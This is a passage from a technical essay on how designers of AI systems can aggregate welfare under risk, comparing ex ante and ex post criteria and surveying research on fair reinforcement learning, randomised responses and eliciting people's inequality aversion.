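The direction of the change follows from the shape of the welfare function. A function is *concave* if the midpoint between two outcomes never scores lower than the average of their scores. Jensen's inequality extends this to any lottery, so for a concave welfare function the ex post score is never higher than the ex ante score. Power means with p at or below 1 are concave, and so are generalised Gini rules that put more weight on the worse-off. A Gini rule with weights of 3/4 and 1/4 gives the same scores as those in the table. The ex ante and ex post scores are equal when everyone's utilities rise and fall in the same proportion, as they do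 in M.

### What each approach gives up

S scores 4.5 ex post and L scores 3, although both groups expect 5 from L and only 4.5 from S. A designer who chooses by the ex post score therefore violates ex ante Pareto. Mild inequality aversion is enough to cause this, since any power mean with p below about 0.74 also ranks S above L.

The ex ante score has the opposite fault. It ranks L above S, but however the coin lands, one group will have 9 and the other 1. The same welfare function scores that result at 3, below the 4.5 from S. Ranking L higher therefore violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that an option is better if its result is better whatever happens. This problem arises for any other p below 1, because L's ex post score is always below 5 and a sure amount for everyone can be chosen between that score and 5. Harsanyi's theorem reflects the same tension.

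The loss of expected utility can be small. Mongin and Pivato compare a coin toss between (9, 81) and (81, 9) with a coin toss between (25, 64) and (64, 25). Each person expects 45 from the first and 44.5 from the second. The square roots of the two people's utilities add up to 12 under either result of the first toss and 13 under either result of the second. A planner who ranks options by this sum would therefore choose the second toss, which lowers each person's expected utility by 0.5 but raises the lowest outcome from 9 to 25.

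Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) defend such choices in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*. Their real-life case is the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision on whether to recommend mammograms. In the four-option example, both groups prefer L only because neither knows which of them will lose. The designer doesn't know either, but knows that one group will lose and that anyone who learned which one would choose S for the sake of equality.

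A defender of ex ante Pareto can reply that the losers faced a good gamble and would have accepted it. This reply is stronger when people did accept the gamble, but users of an assistant rarely know that the answers they receive depend on a random draw, let alone agree to its terms.

### Priority for the worse-off without equality

Formulas that rank sure outcomes identically can rank lotteries differently. In the table below, the first two formulas rank all sure outcomes identically, and so do the last three. Each row averages its formula over the possible outcomes.

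| Formula | F | L | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power mean with p = 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Sum of square roots | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.24 |
| Geometric mean | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Sum of logarithms | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 3.01 |
| Product | 9 | 9 | 41 | 20.25 |

The sum of square roots ranks F, L and M equally. Under F, A contributes 3 and B contributes 1, for a total of 4. Under both L and M, each group has an even chance of contributing 3 or 1, so the expected total is still 4. An expected sum depends only on each person's own chances, not on whether one person's bad result coincides with another's good one. The formula does give priority to the worse-off, but it gives no reason to prefer M to L, which a designer who cares about equality in each outcome should do.

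The formula also ranks S above M. Everyone is always equal under M and expects more from it than from S, so the designer overrules a unanimous preference without gaining any equality. The same thing happens with a single person who can have either 4.5 for sure or a coin toss between 9 and 1. The formula favours 4.5, though the person expects 5 from the toss. If the utilities already reflect that person's attitude to risk, a prioritarian has to explain why the designer should be more cautious on the person's behalf than the person is.

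The product errs in the other direction. It isn't concave, and it scores M at 41 and a sure 5.5 for everyone at 30.25, so M ranks higher even though it gives everyone half a unit less in expectation. A developer who claims to maximise "expected Nash welfare" could mean the product, the geometric mean or the sum of logarithms, and should specify which.

### Fleurbaey's criterion

Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, recommends ranking options by their *expected equally distributed equivalent*. The designer finds the equally distributed equivalent of each possible outcome and averages these figures. The power mean and the geometric mean in the table above are both equally distributed equivalents.

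As Mongin and Pivato explain, the criterion follows from three conditions:

- Statewise dominance holds.
- If there is no risk, the designer respects unanimous preferences.
- If everyone faces the same lottery and always ends up level with everyone else, the designer again respects unanimous preferences.

If the designer regards both (9, 1) and (1, 9) as equally good as 3 for everybody, then by dominance L is as good as a sure 3 for everybody. The same step, applied to each outcome, converts any other option into a lottery in which everyone always ends up with equal utility. People who maximise expected utility all rank those lotteries the same way, and by the third condition the designer must rank them that way too.

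The criterion is appealing because it follows unanimous preferences except where they depend on not knowing who will lose. It works like an ex post rule when the final distribution is known in advance, as in L, and like an ex ante rule when risk creates no inequality, as in M. The sum of square roots fails the third condition because it ranks S above M.

One objection is that the criterion ranks L no higher than F, so it gives no credit for a fair chance, which was Diamond's original complaint. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, look for a way to give that credit. A simpler compromise is to average the ex ante and ex post scores. With equal weights, F scores 3, L 4, M 5 and S 4.5, so L now ranks above F but still below S.

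Mongin and Pivato report Fleurbaey's criticism that such mixtures may combine the faults of both approaches. This mixture does, because it ranks L below S although everyone expects more from L, and it ranks L above a sure 3.9 for everyone although each of L's possible results scores only 3.

Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed another compromise, which scores an option under several sets of weights on people and outcomes and keeps the lowest score. With Mongin and Pivato's four illustrative sets of weights, the scores are 3.4, 4.2, 5 and 4.5, which gives the same order. But it is hard to say what the weights should mean or how a designer should choose them.

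Another difficulty is that the ranking can depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose a third group of the same size gets 4.5 whatever happens. With the geometric mean, the ex post score of M falls to about 4.4 because M puts A and B either ahead of the third group or behind it. S stays at 4.5, so it now comes first. As the number of unaffected people grows, the ranking approaches that of the expected sum of logarithms. A developer testing a change that affects 1% of users could therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether they evaluate only those users or everybody.

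### The dispute in machine learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning face the same choice. A system acts over a series of steps, called an episode. When its actions affect several people, each person gets a separate reward at each step. A person's *return* is their total reward over the episode.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximise expected welfare, the ex post objective. In their example, one policy gives two users rewards of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. Under the first policy, the Nash welfare of the expected rewards is 0.5, but the Nash welfare in every episode is zero. They chose their objective to avoid counting a policy as fair when it is unfair in each episode and balanced only on average.

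Siddique and colleagues, who steer already trained systems towards a Gini rule, take the opposite side. They argue that maximising expected welfare cannot ensure fairness because the welfare function is non-linear, and that the objective must be the welfare of expected returns. This argument is weak because non-linearity explains why the two objectives differ but doesn't favour either. The welfare of expected returns ensures balanced expectations, so it rates L as highly as M.

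Their method also records what each group has received so far in the episode. Maximising expected welfare requires this record, because whether B should get the next benefit depends on what B already has. The record is normally unnecessary for maximising the welfare of expected returns, because a randomised policy that uses only the current state and time step can achieve the same expected returns.

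A better argument for the ex ante objective is that it is easier to optimise. Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest Nash welfare in every case, unless P = NP. Their proof uses an environment where each step presents one indivisible item and each action gives it to one user. Finding the best policy then means finding the best division of the items, which was already known to be hard. The ex ante objective avoids this difficulty because a random policy can give a user a 40% chance of getting an item, much as if the item were divisible.

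Fan and colleagues also offer a practical method. For each possible action, the system estimates each user's future reward separately and adds the reward that user has already received. It then chooses the action whose totals give the highest welfare. In two simulated environments, this method achieved substantially higher expected Nash welfare than training on the best fixed weighted sum of users' rewards.

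The other cost is lack of information about the future. Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026), in *Fair Prophets*, study an algorithm that divides one unit of a resource among n people who arrive in sequence. It learns how much each person would benefit only when they arrive, and must fix their share before seeing the next person. The table shows what fraction of the welfare achieved by a "prophet", who knows everyone's benefit in advance, the algorithm can guarantee. (The paper's parameter α equals 1 − p.)

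| Objective | p | Distributions of benefits known | Only samples available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | From 0 to just below 1 | 1/2 | A small constant |
| Ex ante | Below 0 | 1/2 | 1/n |
| Ex post | Between 0 and 1 | At least 0.19 | A constant that depends on p |
| Ex post | Exactly 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex post | Below 0 | 1/n | 1/n |

Dividing the resource equally gives a guarantee at least as good as 1/n. At p = 0, equal division is also the best ex post policy. Each person's utility is their share times their benefit, so the product of utilities is the product of the shares times the product of the benefits, and equal shares maximise it whatever the benefits are. This doesn't contradict the hardness result for Nash welfare, which concerns indivisible items.

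When p is negative, the score depends mainly on the lowest utilities, so the prophet gives most of the resource to the people who benefit least from each unit. An algorithm can't tell whether somebody who needs even more will arrive later, so it may allocate the resource badly. Under the ex ante objective, it can make up for these mistakes on average if it knows the distributions. These guarantees cover the worst case, and the constant proven for the ex ante objective with samples is only about 0.002, so typical performance may be much better. Still, a developer who divides a fixed amount of expert review among incoming requests should expect a strongly egalitarian ex post rule to be hard to follow.

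### Random responses

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) treat an assistant's policy as a lottery over responses. They recommend the *maximal lottery*, which no other lottery beats in an average head-to-head vote, and show that Nash learning from human feedback approximates it. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the maximal lottery randomises among the three responses. They argue that this reflects the disagreement better than settling on one response by an accident of training.

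Suppose three people's preferences over three responses form such a circle, and each person's first, second and third choices are worth 9, 5 and 1 to them. The lottery picks each response a third of the time, so everyone expects 5 and the ex ante geometric mean is 5. The ex post geometric mean is about 3.6, the same as for always giving any one of the responses. A compromise response worth 4 to everyone would therefore score higher than the lottery ex post but lower ex ante. Randomising helps only a designer who values equal chances, and maximal lotteries don't reliably provide them. When one response wins every majority vote, the lottery always picks it, and the minority has no chance of getting the response it prefers.

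The number of coin tosses also affects how much inequality a test detects. In L, one toss settles the result for everybody. If an assistant instead tosses a coin in every conversation, about half the members of each group get 9 and half get 1. Both group averages are then close to 5 in every outcome, so an ex post test on those averages gives about 5. The geometric mean across individuals is still 3. A developer who compares only groups could wrongly conclude that randomising had removed the inequality, which now exists between members of the same group.

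### Luck over repeated use

Most people use an assistant many times, so good and bad luck can even out. Suppose the assistant repeats L with a new toss for each use, and only each group's average utility over all its uses matters. The expected geometric mean of the two averages is 3 after one use, 4 after two, about 4.36 after three and 4.54 after four. After four or more uses, L beats S even ex post, and after ten it reaches 4.83. F stays at 3 regardless of the number of uses.

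An ex post rule has to specify the period that counts as one outcome, such as a response, a conversation or a year. The longer the period, the less the choice between ex ante and ex post matters, but only if two conditions hold. First, the draws must be independent. The luck involved in training a model fails this condition because it is not redrawn for each conversation. If a training run happens to produce a style that suits some users better than others, it will keep favouring them until the developer replaces the model. Second, good results must compensate for bad ones, and nine excellent recipes don't make up for one dangerous medical answer.

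Taking turns works better than tossing a coin. Alternating between (9, 1) and (1, 9) gives both groups an average of exactly 5 after every second use, but the system has to keep a record of whose turn it is. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys groceries for a household whose members like different desserts. To be fair over time, the assistant has to take account of who got their favourite in previous weeks.

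*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) compares several kinds of memory. In one example, Alice and Bob share a donut and a cake in each round. The donut is worth 0.5 to each of them, while the cake is worth 0.2 to Alice and 0.3 to Bob. Maximin without memory gives Alice the donut every time, because the worse-off person then gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. After ten rounds, Alice has a total of 5 and Bob has 3.

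A system with perfect recall adds up each person's past utility and would correct this imbalance. But if Alice had been the only user for ten rounds before Bob joined, it would give Bob everything until he caught up, which Kumar and Yeoh think could be unfair to Alice. They propose a memory that fades:

new record = γ × old record + utility in this round

A γ of 0 means no memory, and a γ of 1 means perfect recall. At 0.9, what happened 22 rounds ago counts about a tenth as much as what happens now.

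Systems also learn more easily with fading memory. Under perfect recall, the totals keep growing, so the system keeps encountering combinations it has never seen. With a γ of 0.9, no record can exceed ten times the highest utility available in a round. In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments, a system learned fair policies with fading memory but failed to do so with perfect recall as the number of rounds increased. They also cite psychological evidence that people give less weight to distant events when judging fairness. Neither point shows that an old disadvantage has stopped mattering, especially if the person is still living with its effects.

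### Errors that hit everyone at once

An assistant's errors can affect users separately or all at once. Suppose each user normally has a utility of 9 but has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious error that reduces it to 1. Each user's expected utility is then 8.992, a loss of 0.008.

If the errors strike users independently, about one user in 1,000 will end up at 1, and the geometric mean across a large population will be about 8.980. That is a loss of 0.020, about two and a half times the average loss of 0.008 per user. With a p of −1, the loss is about 0.071, nearly nine times the average. If the same error instead hits everybody or nobody, no inequality arises, and the expected equally distributed equivalent falls by only 0.008. The ex post designer will therefore spend more than the ex ante one to prevent independent errors, but no more to prevent shared ones.

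Mongin and Pivato report a related observation by Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico. Ex post rules typically devote more resources to risks that give everyone a small chance of harm but end up severely harming only a few people. Adler and Sanchirico support this and argue that policymakers should attend to "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects".

The preference for shared errors over scattered ones is harder to accept. If an assistant gives all its users the same wrong dosage, pharmacies and hospitals may be overwhelmed, and nobody can check the answer against a friend's. These effects lower everyone's utility, so that shared outcome should have a value below 1. A designer who still thinks shared failures are worse after that correction needs a separate term for them. Ralph Keeney and Robert Winkler proposed a formula of this kind in 1985, with one term for avoiding catastrophe,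 one for equal chances and one for equal results.

### An objective based on people's power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) design an objective for an AI system that has to compare people, points in time and uncertain futures at once. The objective replaces utility with power, meaning a person's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, so the system doesn't need to know what anybody wants. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) revises the formula and derives much of it from explicit conditions.

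For each possible goal, the system estimates the probability that a person could attain it if they had that goal, discounted for delay. It raises each probability to a power ζ and adds the results to get an effective number of attainable goals, x. The person's power is log₂ x bits, so somebody who can choose between eight goals with certainty has 3 bits. Setting ζ above 1 rewards reliability. With the suggested ζ of 2, a choice between two certain goals counts as two goals, while a choice between two coin tosses whose four possible results are different goals counts as one.

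The next step combines people:

P = −log₂(x₁^(−ξ) + … + xₙ^(−ξ))

For a fixed population, this ranks situations exactly as a power mean of the effective numbers of goals does, with p = −ξ. In terms of bits, it is a Kolm rule. The 2025 version sets ξ at 1. Reducing one person from two options to one can then never be justified by giving more options to one other person who starts with two, however many they gain. But it can be justified if two other people each go from two options to more than four. The 2026 paper proves that a ξ for which 2^ξ − 1 is at least k is enough to rule out the trade when k other people gain. That means a ξ of about 10 for 1,000 people and about 30 for a billion, which is close to maximin.

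The remaining steps combine moments in time and then possible futures:

L = −log₂ E[(sum over time of γ^t × 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

Here E is the expected value, γ discounts later moments, η penalises uneven power over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty. The 2025 version uses a plain expectation, which corresponds to ρ = 1.

The system's objective looks like an ex post rule because it compares people within each possible future before averaging over futures, but it differs from Fleurbaey's criterion. If the numbers in the four-option example are effective numbers of goals at a single moment, and ξ, η and ρ are all 1, the system minimises the expected value of 1/x for A plus 1/x for B. This is 1.11 for F, L and M and 0.44 for S, so the objective behaves like the sum of square roots. With an η of 1.1, which the 2025 experiment used, M becomes worse than F and L, so the system ranks leaving B far behind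 for certain above risking both groups having little power at the same time.

The conditions in the 2026 paper don't require this. They also allow a negative ρ. Setting ρ to −1 and both ξ and η to 1 would rank these four options by their expected harmonic mean, an expected equally distributed equivalent, and put M first. Heitzig and Potham choose a positive ρ because they want the system to reduce uncertainty.

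The objective also gives some credit for fair chances, because a person's power at any moment includes what they might attain later. Just before the toss in L, each group can be sure of one goal and, if the nine goals include that one, has a half chance of being able to attain any of the other eight. With a ζ of 2 and no discount for delay, this counts as three goals for each group. Under F, one group has nine goals and the other has one. The objective therefore favours L just before the toss, as Diamond would have wanted, without a separate term for fair chances.

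A drawback of comparing people moment by moment is that two histories with the same levels of power at each moment get the same score, even if one person is always behind in the first and people take turns in the second. An appendix to the 2026 paper describes an alternative that combines each person's power over their lifetime before comparing people. With ξ above 1, this version penalises lasting disadvantage. It also averages over each person's possible futures before comparing people, which makes the objective ex ante rather than mainly ex post, so it favours L over F even without counting the moment before the toss.

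The reasons for comparing people first are mostly practical. Doing so gives a measure of humanity's present power, which is useful for comparing generations and can serve as a step-by-step reward in training. Heitzig and Potham add that climate economists usually aggregate across people before aggregating over time, while welfare philosophers more often consider whole lives.

The only experiment so far is a small one from 2025, in which a simulated robot shared a grid with a person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. The grid had only one person on it, so the experiment did not test how the objective divides power between people.

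## Learning the trade-off from people's judgments

Every inequality-averse rule contains a number that somebody has to set, such as p in the power mean or q in the Kolm rule. A designer can choose the number and defend it, or try to infer it from people's choices. The inference works only if respondents understand the question, have the same utilities in mind as the designer, and are thinking about equality rather than their own safety.

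### Fitting p to past decisions

During the Covid-19 pandemic, US health officials made thousands of decisions about schools, restaurants and masks, each of which helped some people and hurt others. Pardeshi and colleagues ask which welfare function such officials were maximising, assuming they were acting in the public interest. The answer could help people understand a decision-maker's priorities, or help a system imitate a decision-maker who has done well.

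Their method describes each option by a list of everyone's utilities, and it accepts two kinds of data. The decision-maker may give each list a welfare score, or may only say which of two lists is better. Past decisions usually provide only comparisons. The method then looks for the p that best fits the data, along with a weight for each person if the weights are unknown. If the comparisons contain errors, it can also estimate how consistent the decision-maker is, using a variant of the Bradley–Terry model:

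probability of preferring list u to list v = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (log M_p(u) − log M_p(v))))

When τ is 0, the decision-maker chooses at random, and a higher τ means more reliable choices. Two lists with nearly the same power mean are hard to tell apart at any τ.

If the weights are known, one accurate score can be enough to find p, because the power mean of an unequal list always rises as p rises. In the running example, an official who considers policy 1 exactly as good as giving everybody a utility of 5 has a p of about 0.29.

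Comparisons only narrow p to a range. Suppose the official prefers policy 2 to policy 1, which implies that p is below about 0.6, and prefers policy 1 to an option that gives everybody 4. The power mean of policy 1 is 4 when p is about −0.14, so p must be between about −0.14 and 0.6. This range rules out both the utilitarian sum and maximin, and is narrow enough to select policy 2.

Some comparisons are less helpful for estimating p. Suppose three people could have utilities of 10, 3 and 3, or of 6.5, 6.5 and 2.5. The first option has the larger sum and the larger minimum, but the smaller product. Somebody who prefers the first option has a p either above about 0.7 or below about −3.5, so a near-utilitarian and a strong egalitarian would give the same answer. In an earlier draft, Pardeshi and colleagues plotted a pair of six-person options whose ranking reverses five times as p rises.

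The table shows how the number of examples needed grows with the number of people, d.

| Data | Weights known | Weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare scores | Does not depend on d | d log d |
| Comparisons without errors | log d | d log d |
| Comparisons with a share ρ of wrong answers | log d / (1 − 2ρ)² | d log d / (1 − 2ρ)² |
| Comparisons that follow the formula with τ | Does not depend on d | d log d |

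With more people, a ranking can reverse more often as p changes, which is why comparisons require more data than scores even when the weights are known. Wrong answers increase the number of comparisons needed. The third row implies about 2.8 times as many if 20% of the answers are wrong, and 25 times as many if 40% are. The last row measures success by how well the model predicts probabilities rather than verdicts, and the amount of data it requires also grows with the square of the largest τ allowed and with the range of utilities. A developer who compares a few groups rather than millions of individuals has a small d, so none of these requirements is prohibitive.

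However, the guarantees cover predictions about new cases, not the value of p. If the verdicts in the data seldom depend on p, a fitted rule can predict nearly every verdict and still have the wrong p.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method using data from a US nonprofit that transports donated food to hundreds of organisations. Earlier researchers had estimated a utility function for each of 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipients, from features such as travel time, local poverty and the time since the last donation. Pardeshi and colleagues chose a p and a set of weights, used them to generate noisy verdicts, and checked whether their method could recover the values. The method tried many values of p and fitted the weights for each one.

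With welfare scores and a true p of 2.72, the estimates approached the true value as the data grew and the noise fell. With comparisons and a true p of −1.62, the weights and predictions improved with more data, but the estimates of p varied more, probably because changing p affects the fit less when p is negative. The method is therefore least precise for egalitarian rules, where Parfit also expected people's own answers to be vague. The researchers generated the verdicts, so the experiments show that the method can recover a known rule, but not what trade-off the nonprofit was making.

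The method also needs everyone's utilities in advance, and errors in them distort the estimate of p. Suppose the official prefers policy 2 to policy 3. With the original utilities, this preference implies a p above about −6.6, which is evidence against extreme egalitarianism. If C's true utilities are three times as large, the same preference implies a p below about 0.6, which is evidence against the utilitarian sum.

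When the weights are unknown, favouring one person can also look like aversion to inequality. An official who prefers policy 2 to policy 1 might be averse to inequality, or might add up utilities and give C more than about 43% of the weight. Asking about options where A or B is worst off would distinguish the two, because only an official who is averse to inequality would then side with the person who is worst off.

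### Asking people to choose between distributions

Researchers can also show people hypothetical distributions and ask which is best. In the study of compromises by Moore and colleagues, participants preferred the proposal with the largest product to the one with the largest sum. The study also tested how much the presentation mattered by showing about 100 US participants in each condition the numbers alone or with charts. The proposal with the largest sum covered the most area in the area chart, while the proposal with the largest product was the biggest box in the volume chart.

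| Charts shown | Chose largest product | Chose largest sum | Chose the joint favourite when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| Area | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Volume | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |

Participants chose among three proposals, so random answers would score 33%. Most people who saw the area chart chose the proposal with the largest product, even though the chart should have favored the utilitarian sum. In the last column, only 42% of participants who saw no charts chose the proposal that both rules ranked first. This suggests that many had trouble reading the problem, so surveys that only show numbers may be unreliable.

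Moore and colleagues also compared the product with maximin and with a rule that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum. Participants preferred the product to maximin, and to the penalised sum at every penalty size where the two rules disagreed.

These results don't establish that people's p is 0. In the example where the choice is between savings of $1, $101 and $101 and savings of $51 for everyone, any p below about 0.53 favours equal savings, and so does maximin. The main set of scenarios used only outcomes of 1, 51 and 101, so the choices were usually this stark. Participants may also have thought that a person's second $50 matters less than their first. They could then have chosen equal savings for the greater total benefit, without caring about equality. The study partly addresses this by also using outcomes such as waiting days and years of life, but participants could think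 the same about those.

### The veil of ignorance

People who know how a rule would affect them may choose whatever benefits them. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair principles are the ones people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own position in society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, applied this idea to principles for AI in five studies with 2,508 participants. People behind the veil were more likely than people who knew their position to choose principles that prioritise the worst-off. They were also more likely to endorse such a principle when they later reflected on it.

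A veil removes one source of bias but introduces another, people's attitudes to risk. To somebody who doesn't know their position, policy 1 is a gamble with a two-in-three chance of 9 and a one-in-three chance of 1. Someone who cares only about themselves may prefer policy 2 simply because they dislike risk. If they maximize the expected logarithm of their payoff, for instance, they will rank the policies exactly as Nash welfare does. A researcher who fitted p to their choices would get p = 0 and could mistake their caution for a concern about equality.

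This problem wouldn't arise if the numbers were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, because a self-interested chooser would then maximise the average, like Harsanyi's observer. But most experiments describe money, health or satisfaction instead.

Weidinger and colleagues attribute the veil's effect to people thinking more about fairness, rather than to their politics or attitudes to risk. This supports using a veil to choose between principles, but it doesn't give a value of p, because a preference for helping the worst-off is compatible with many degrees of inequality aversion.

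### Separating risk from inequality

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) measured the two attitudes separately. They surveyed 300 people in April 2025, with quotas to match the UK population by age, sex and party. Participants rated five imaginary lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and the median ratings were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

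Each participant then faced two kinds of choice. In the personal version, they chose between a guaranteed life and a medical treatment that could lead to a better or a worse one. In the societal version, they acted as a policymaker and chose between the same life for everyone and a policy that would make some people better off and others worse off. They were told that the policy would affect them too, but not how. The chance of the worse outcome started at one in two and fell in steps, to as low as one in a million, until the participant accepted the treatment or policy.

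In the typical personal choice between non-fatal outcomes, the median participant accepted a one-in-five chance of the worse life but refused a one-in-two chance. In the societal version, the median participant accepted a policy that left one person in ten worse off but refused one that left one in five worse off. Across all the non-fatal choices, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality. Cooper and colleagues report that 73% were more averse to inequality than to personal risk, though this figure seems, from their table, to include people equally averse to both. The two attitudes were correlated (0.62), and neither was related to political views.

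If inequality aversion were only fear of ending up badly off, the two kinds of choice should have matched. The gap suggests an additional concern, but it may not be about equality. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more careful when they decide for others, whose preferences they don't know. The order and setting of the choices may also have contributed to the gap, since the personal choices came first and had a medical setting, while the societal ones had a policy setting.

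A cleaner test would compare the earlier options L and M. Both give each group an even chance of 9 or 1, but in M the groups always end up equal. Someone who only fears a bad result would be indifferent between them, so a preference for M would have to come from a concern about equality.

The survey also shows that the choice of family affects the result. The median answer to the societal question was the same whether the lives at stake were rated 2, 4 and 6, or 4, 6 and 8, or 6, 8 and 10. If utility is life satisfaction, those answers imply a p of about −2.2, −4 and −5.9 respectively, so no single power mean fits them. A Kolm rule with a q of about −0.9 fits all three, because it depends only on the gaps between people. A designer who fits only power means would miss this better fit. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the medians may come from different people and the odds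 changed in large steps.

Cooper and colleagues used their estimates to calculate an equally distributed equivalent for the UK, where average life satisfaction was 7.45. After averaging participants' utility curves, they found that the actual distribution was as good as everyone having a satisfaction of 6.99 according to the personal choices, and 6.53 according to the societal ones. Part of the gap between these figures and the average may reflect how people treat small probabilities. If participants overweight them as much as a typical person in an earlier experiment, every estimate moves closer to the average. That correction is uncertain because it extrapolates from probabilities of 1% down to one in a million.

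### What case-by-case questions miss

The questions so far all describe a complete distribution. Developers more often ask about single cases, such as which of two responses to a prompt is better. Flanigan and Si (2026) show in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that such questions can completely fail to reveal a respondent's concern for equality, even if the respondent answers any number of them honestly.

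In their simplest example, a rule must assign two equally valuable goods to two recipients, a and b. An egalitarian wants each recipient to get one, and doesn't mind who gets which. The developer asks, "Who should get the first good?" The egalitarian would pick whichever recipient isn't getting the second good, but the question doesn't specify who that is. The reasons for choosing a and b are equally strong, so they cancel out. The same happens when the developer asks about the second good.

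Now suppose the respondent puts 90% of the weight on equality and 10% on favouring a, who is a relative. Equality has no effect on either answer, so the respondent favours a both times. A developer who takes the answers at face value will conclude that a should get both goods. If each of the respondent's two aims is scored from 0 to 1, giving both goods to a has a weighted score of 0.1, while giving each recipient one good scores 0.95.

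Flanigan and Si prove that this doesn't depend on the method of analysis. When a concern cancels out exactly in every question, the answers are compatible with any weight on it below 100%, including zero. A higher weight on it weakens the influence of the other concerns, but that looks like ordinary inconsistency in the answers. The proof assumes that respondents make no distinction between the ways the rule might behave elsewhere. Somebody who guesses that b usually loses out may answer differently, but the developer would have to know about that guess to interpret the answer.

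When the reasons don't cancel exactly, the answers can be misleading. For example, someone who wants recipient a to receive slightly more than half of the goods will lean towards a in each case, so a developer who adds up the cases will give a everything. With three or more recipients, an egalitarian's answer always depends on what happens elsewhere, as long as everyone has something to gain.

The problem matters for an assistant because users who compare two responses cannot see whether the same group keeps getting the worse one. One remedy is to give respondents the missing information, for example that b has already received a good. Another is to have them compare whole outcomes, as Pardeshi and colleagues do. Respondents who prefer giving a and b one good each to giving a two goods reveal something about how they value equality.

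Flanigan and Si propose asking people for their priorities directly. The developer would first ask them to describe how the rule should and shouldn't behave, then to explain their answers to particular cases, adding any new priorities that come up. Each priority becomes a formula that scores the whole rule, and the comparisons help estimate the weights. If some priorities always cancel out, the developer can't learn their weights from single cases, even with the formulas, and would still need to ask other questions.

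Translating words into formulas is the weakest step. "Nobody should be left behind" could mean maximin, a minimum threshold or a strongly negative p, and people may not know which they mean. The developer could show them cases where the formulas disagree, such as policies 2 and 3, and ask which result they had in mind.

Some people can't choose because they care strongly about both total benefit and equality. Flanigan and Si reviewed interviews in which 20 people explained their choices about kidney allocation, and found signs of indecision in 18 of them. They then simulated people who, when undecided, favoured whichever candidate most resembled themselves. Forcing these people to choose lost 2.6% of the available utility on average, but up to 39% in the worst case. In other simulations, a learner that accepted "I can't decide" as an answer usually needed far fewer questions to find the weights.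 This result depends on people reporting indecision honestly rather than using it to avoid a difficult question.

### Asking what people would accept

A customer or regulator who cannot describe a welfare function may still be able to say whether a specific proposal is acceptable. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) uses such answers to choose a lottery over versions of a system.

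In their example, a cautious chatbot gives harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts and refuses 15% of harmless requests, while a permissive one gives harmful replies to 0.9% and refuses 3%. A developer can send each conversation to a version chosen at random. A safety team that allows 0.5% harmful replies requires at least 50% of conversations to go to the cautious version. A customer who allows 10% refusals accepts at most 58%. Any share in between satisfies both, although neither version does so alone. If a regulator then limits harmful replies to 0.3%, at least 75% of conversations must go to the cautious version, and no mixture satisfies everyone.

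The developer can find each limit by asking about one mixture at a time and halving the remaining range after each answer. It then has to decide how to distribute the violations among people. Acceptance and rejection don't show how much each percentage point matters to a person, so Teh and Goldberg measure the distance from a mixture to the nearest point on that person's boundary between acceptable and unacceptable mixtures. They minimise the power mean of these distances. Because the distances are losses rather than utilities, the exponent p is at least 1, and a larger p gives more weight to the worst violation.

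In this example, when p is 1, every share from 58% to 75% scores the same, because moving towards one limit means moving the same distance away from the other. When p is larger, the best share is the midpoint, where two thirds of conversations go to the cautious version. The assistant then gives harmful replies to about 0.37% of risky prompts and refuses 11% of harmless requests.

The number of questions needed for n people and m versions grows in proportion to n × m × log(1/ε), where ε is the precision of people's scores and thresholds. If approximate results are enough, the developer can question a random sample whose size doesn't depend on n. Some people will accept certain versions but no mixture that includes any of the others. If they reject at least two versions, the developer may not be able to learn from their answers how quickly a mixture gets worse as it moves away from what they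 accept.

In a simulation with three clusters of people, raising p from 1 to infinity reduced the largest violation from 0.391 to 0.225 but increased the average from 0.047 to 0.066. The developer still has to choose p, because the answers show only each person's limits. Teh and Goldberg add that requirements with no exceptions should restrict which mixtures the developer considers, rather than being traded off against other requirements.

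The model also can't represent the answers of one kind of egalitarian. It assumes that people judge a lottery by its expected score, so anyone who accepts a mixture must also accept at least one of the versions in it. But someone who shares Diamond's view might accept a coin toss between an assistant that always favours A and one that always favours B, while rejecting both assistants.

### When people disagree about equality

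Each of these methods can estimate one person's view of the trade-off, but people's views differ, and combining them requires another aggregation rule. When Cooper and colleagues calculated the equally distributed equivalent for the UK, averaging the utility curves from the societal choices gave 6.53, while using the median curve gave 5.69. This difference of 0.84 points is nearly as large as the 0.92 points by which inequality lowered the first figure. To average the curves, they also had to put them on a common scale, so they gave each curve the same variance across the UK population.

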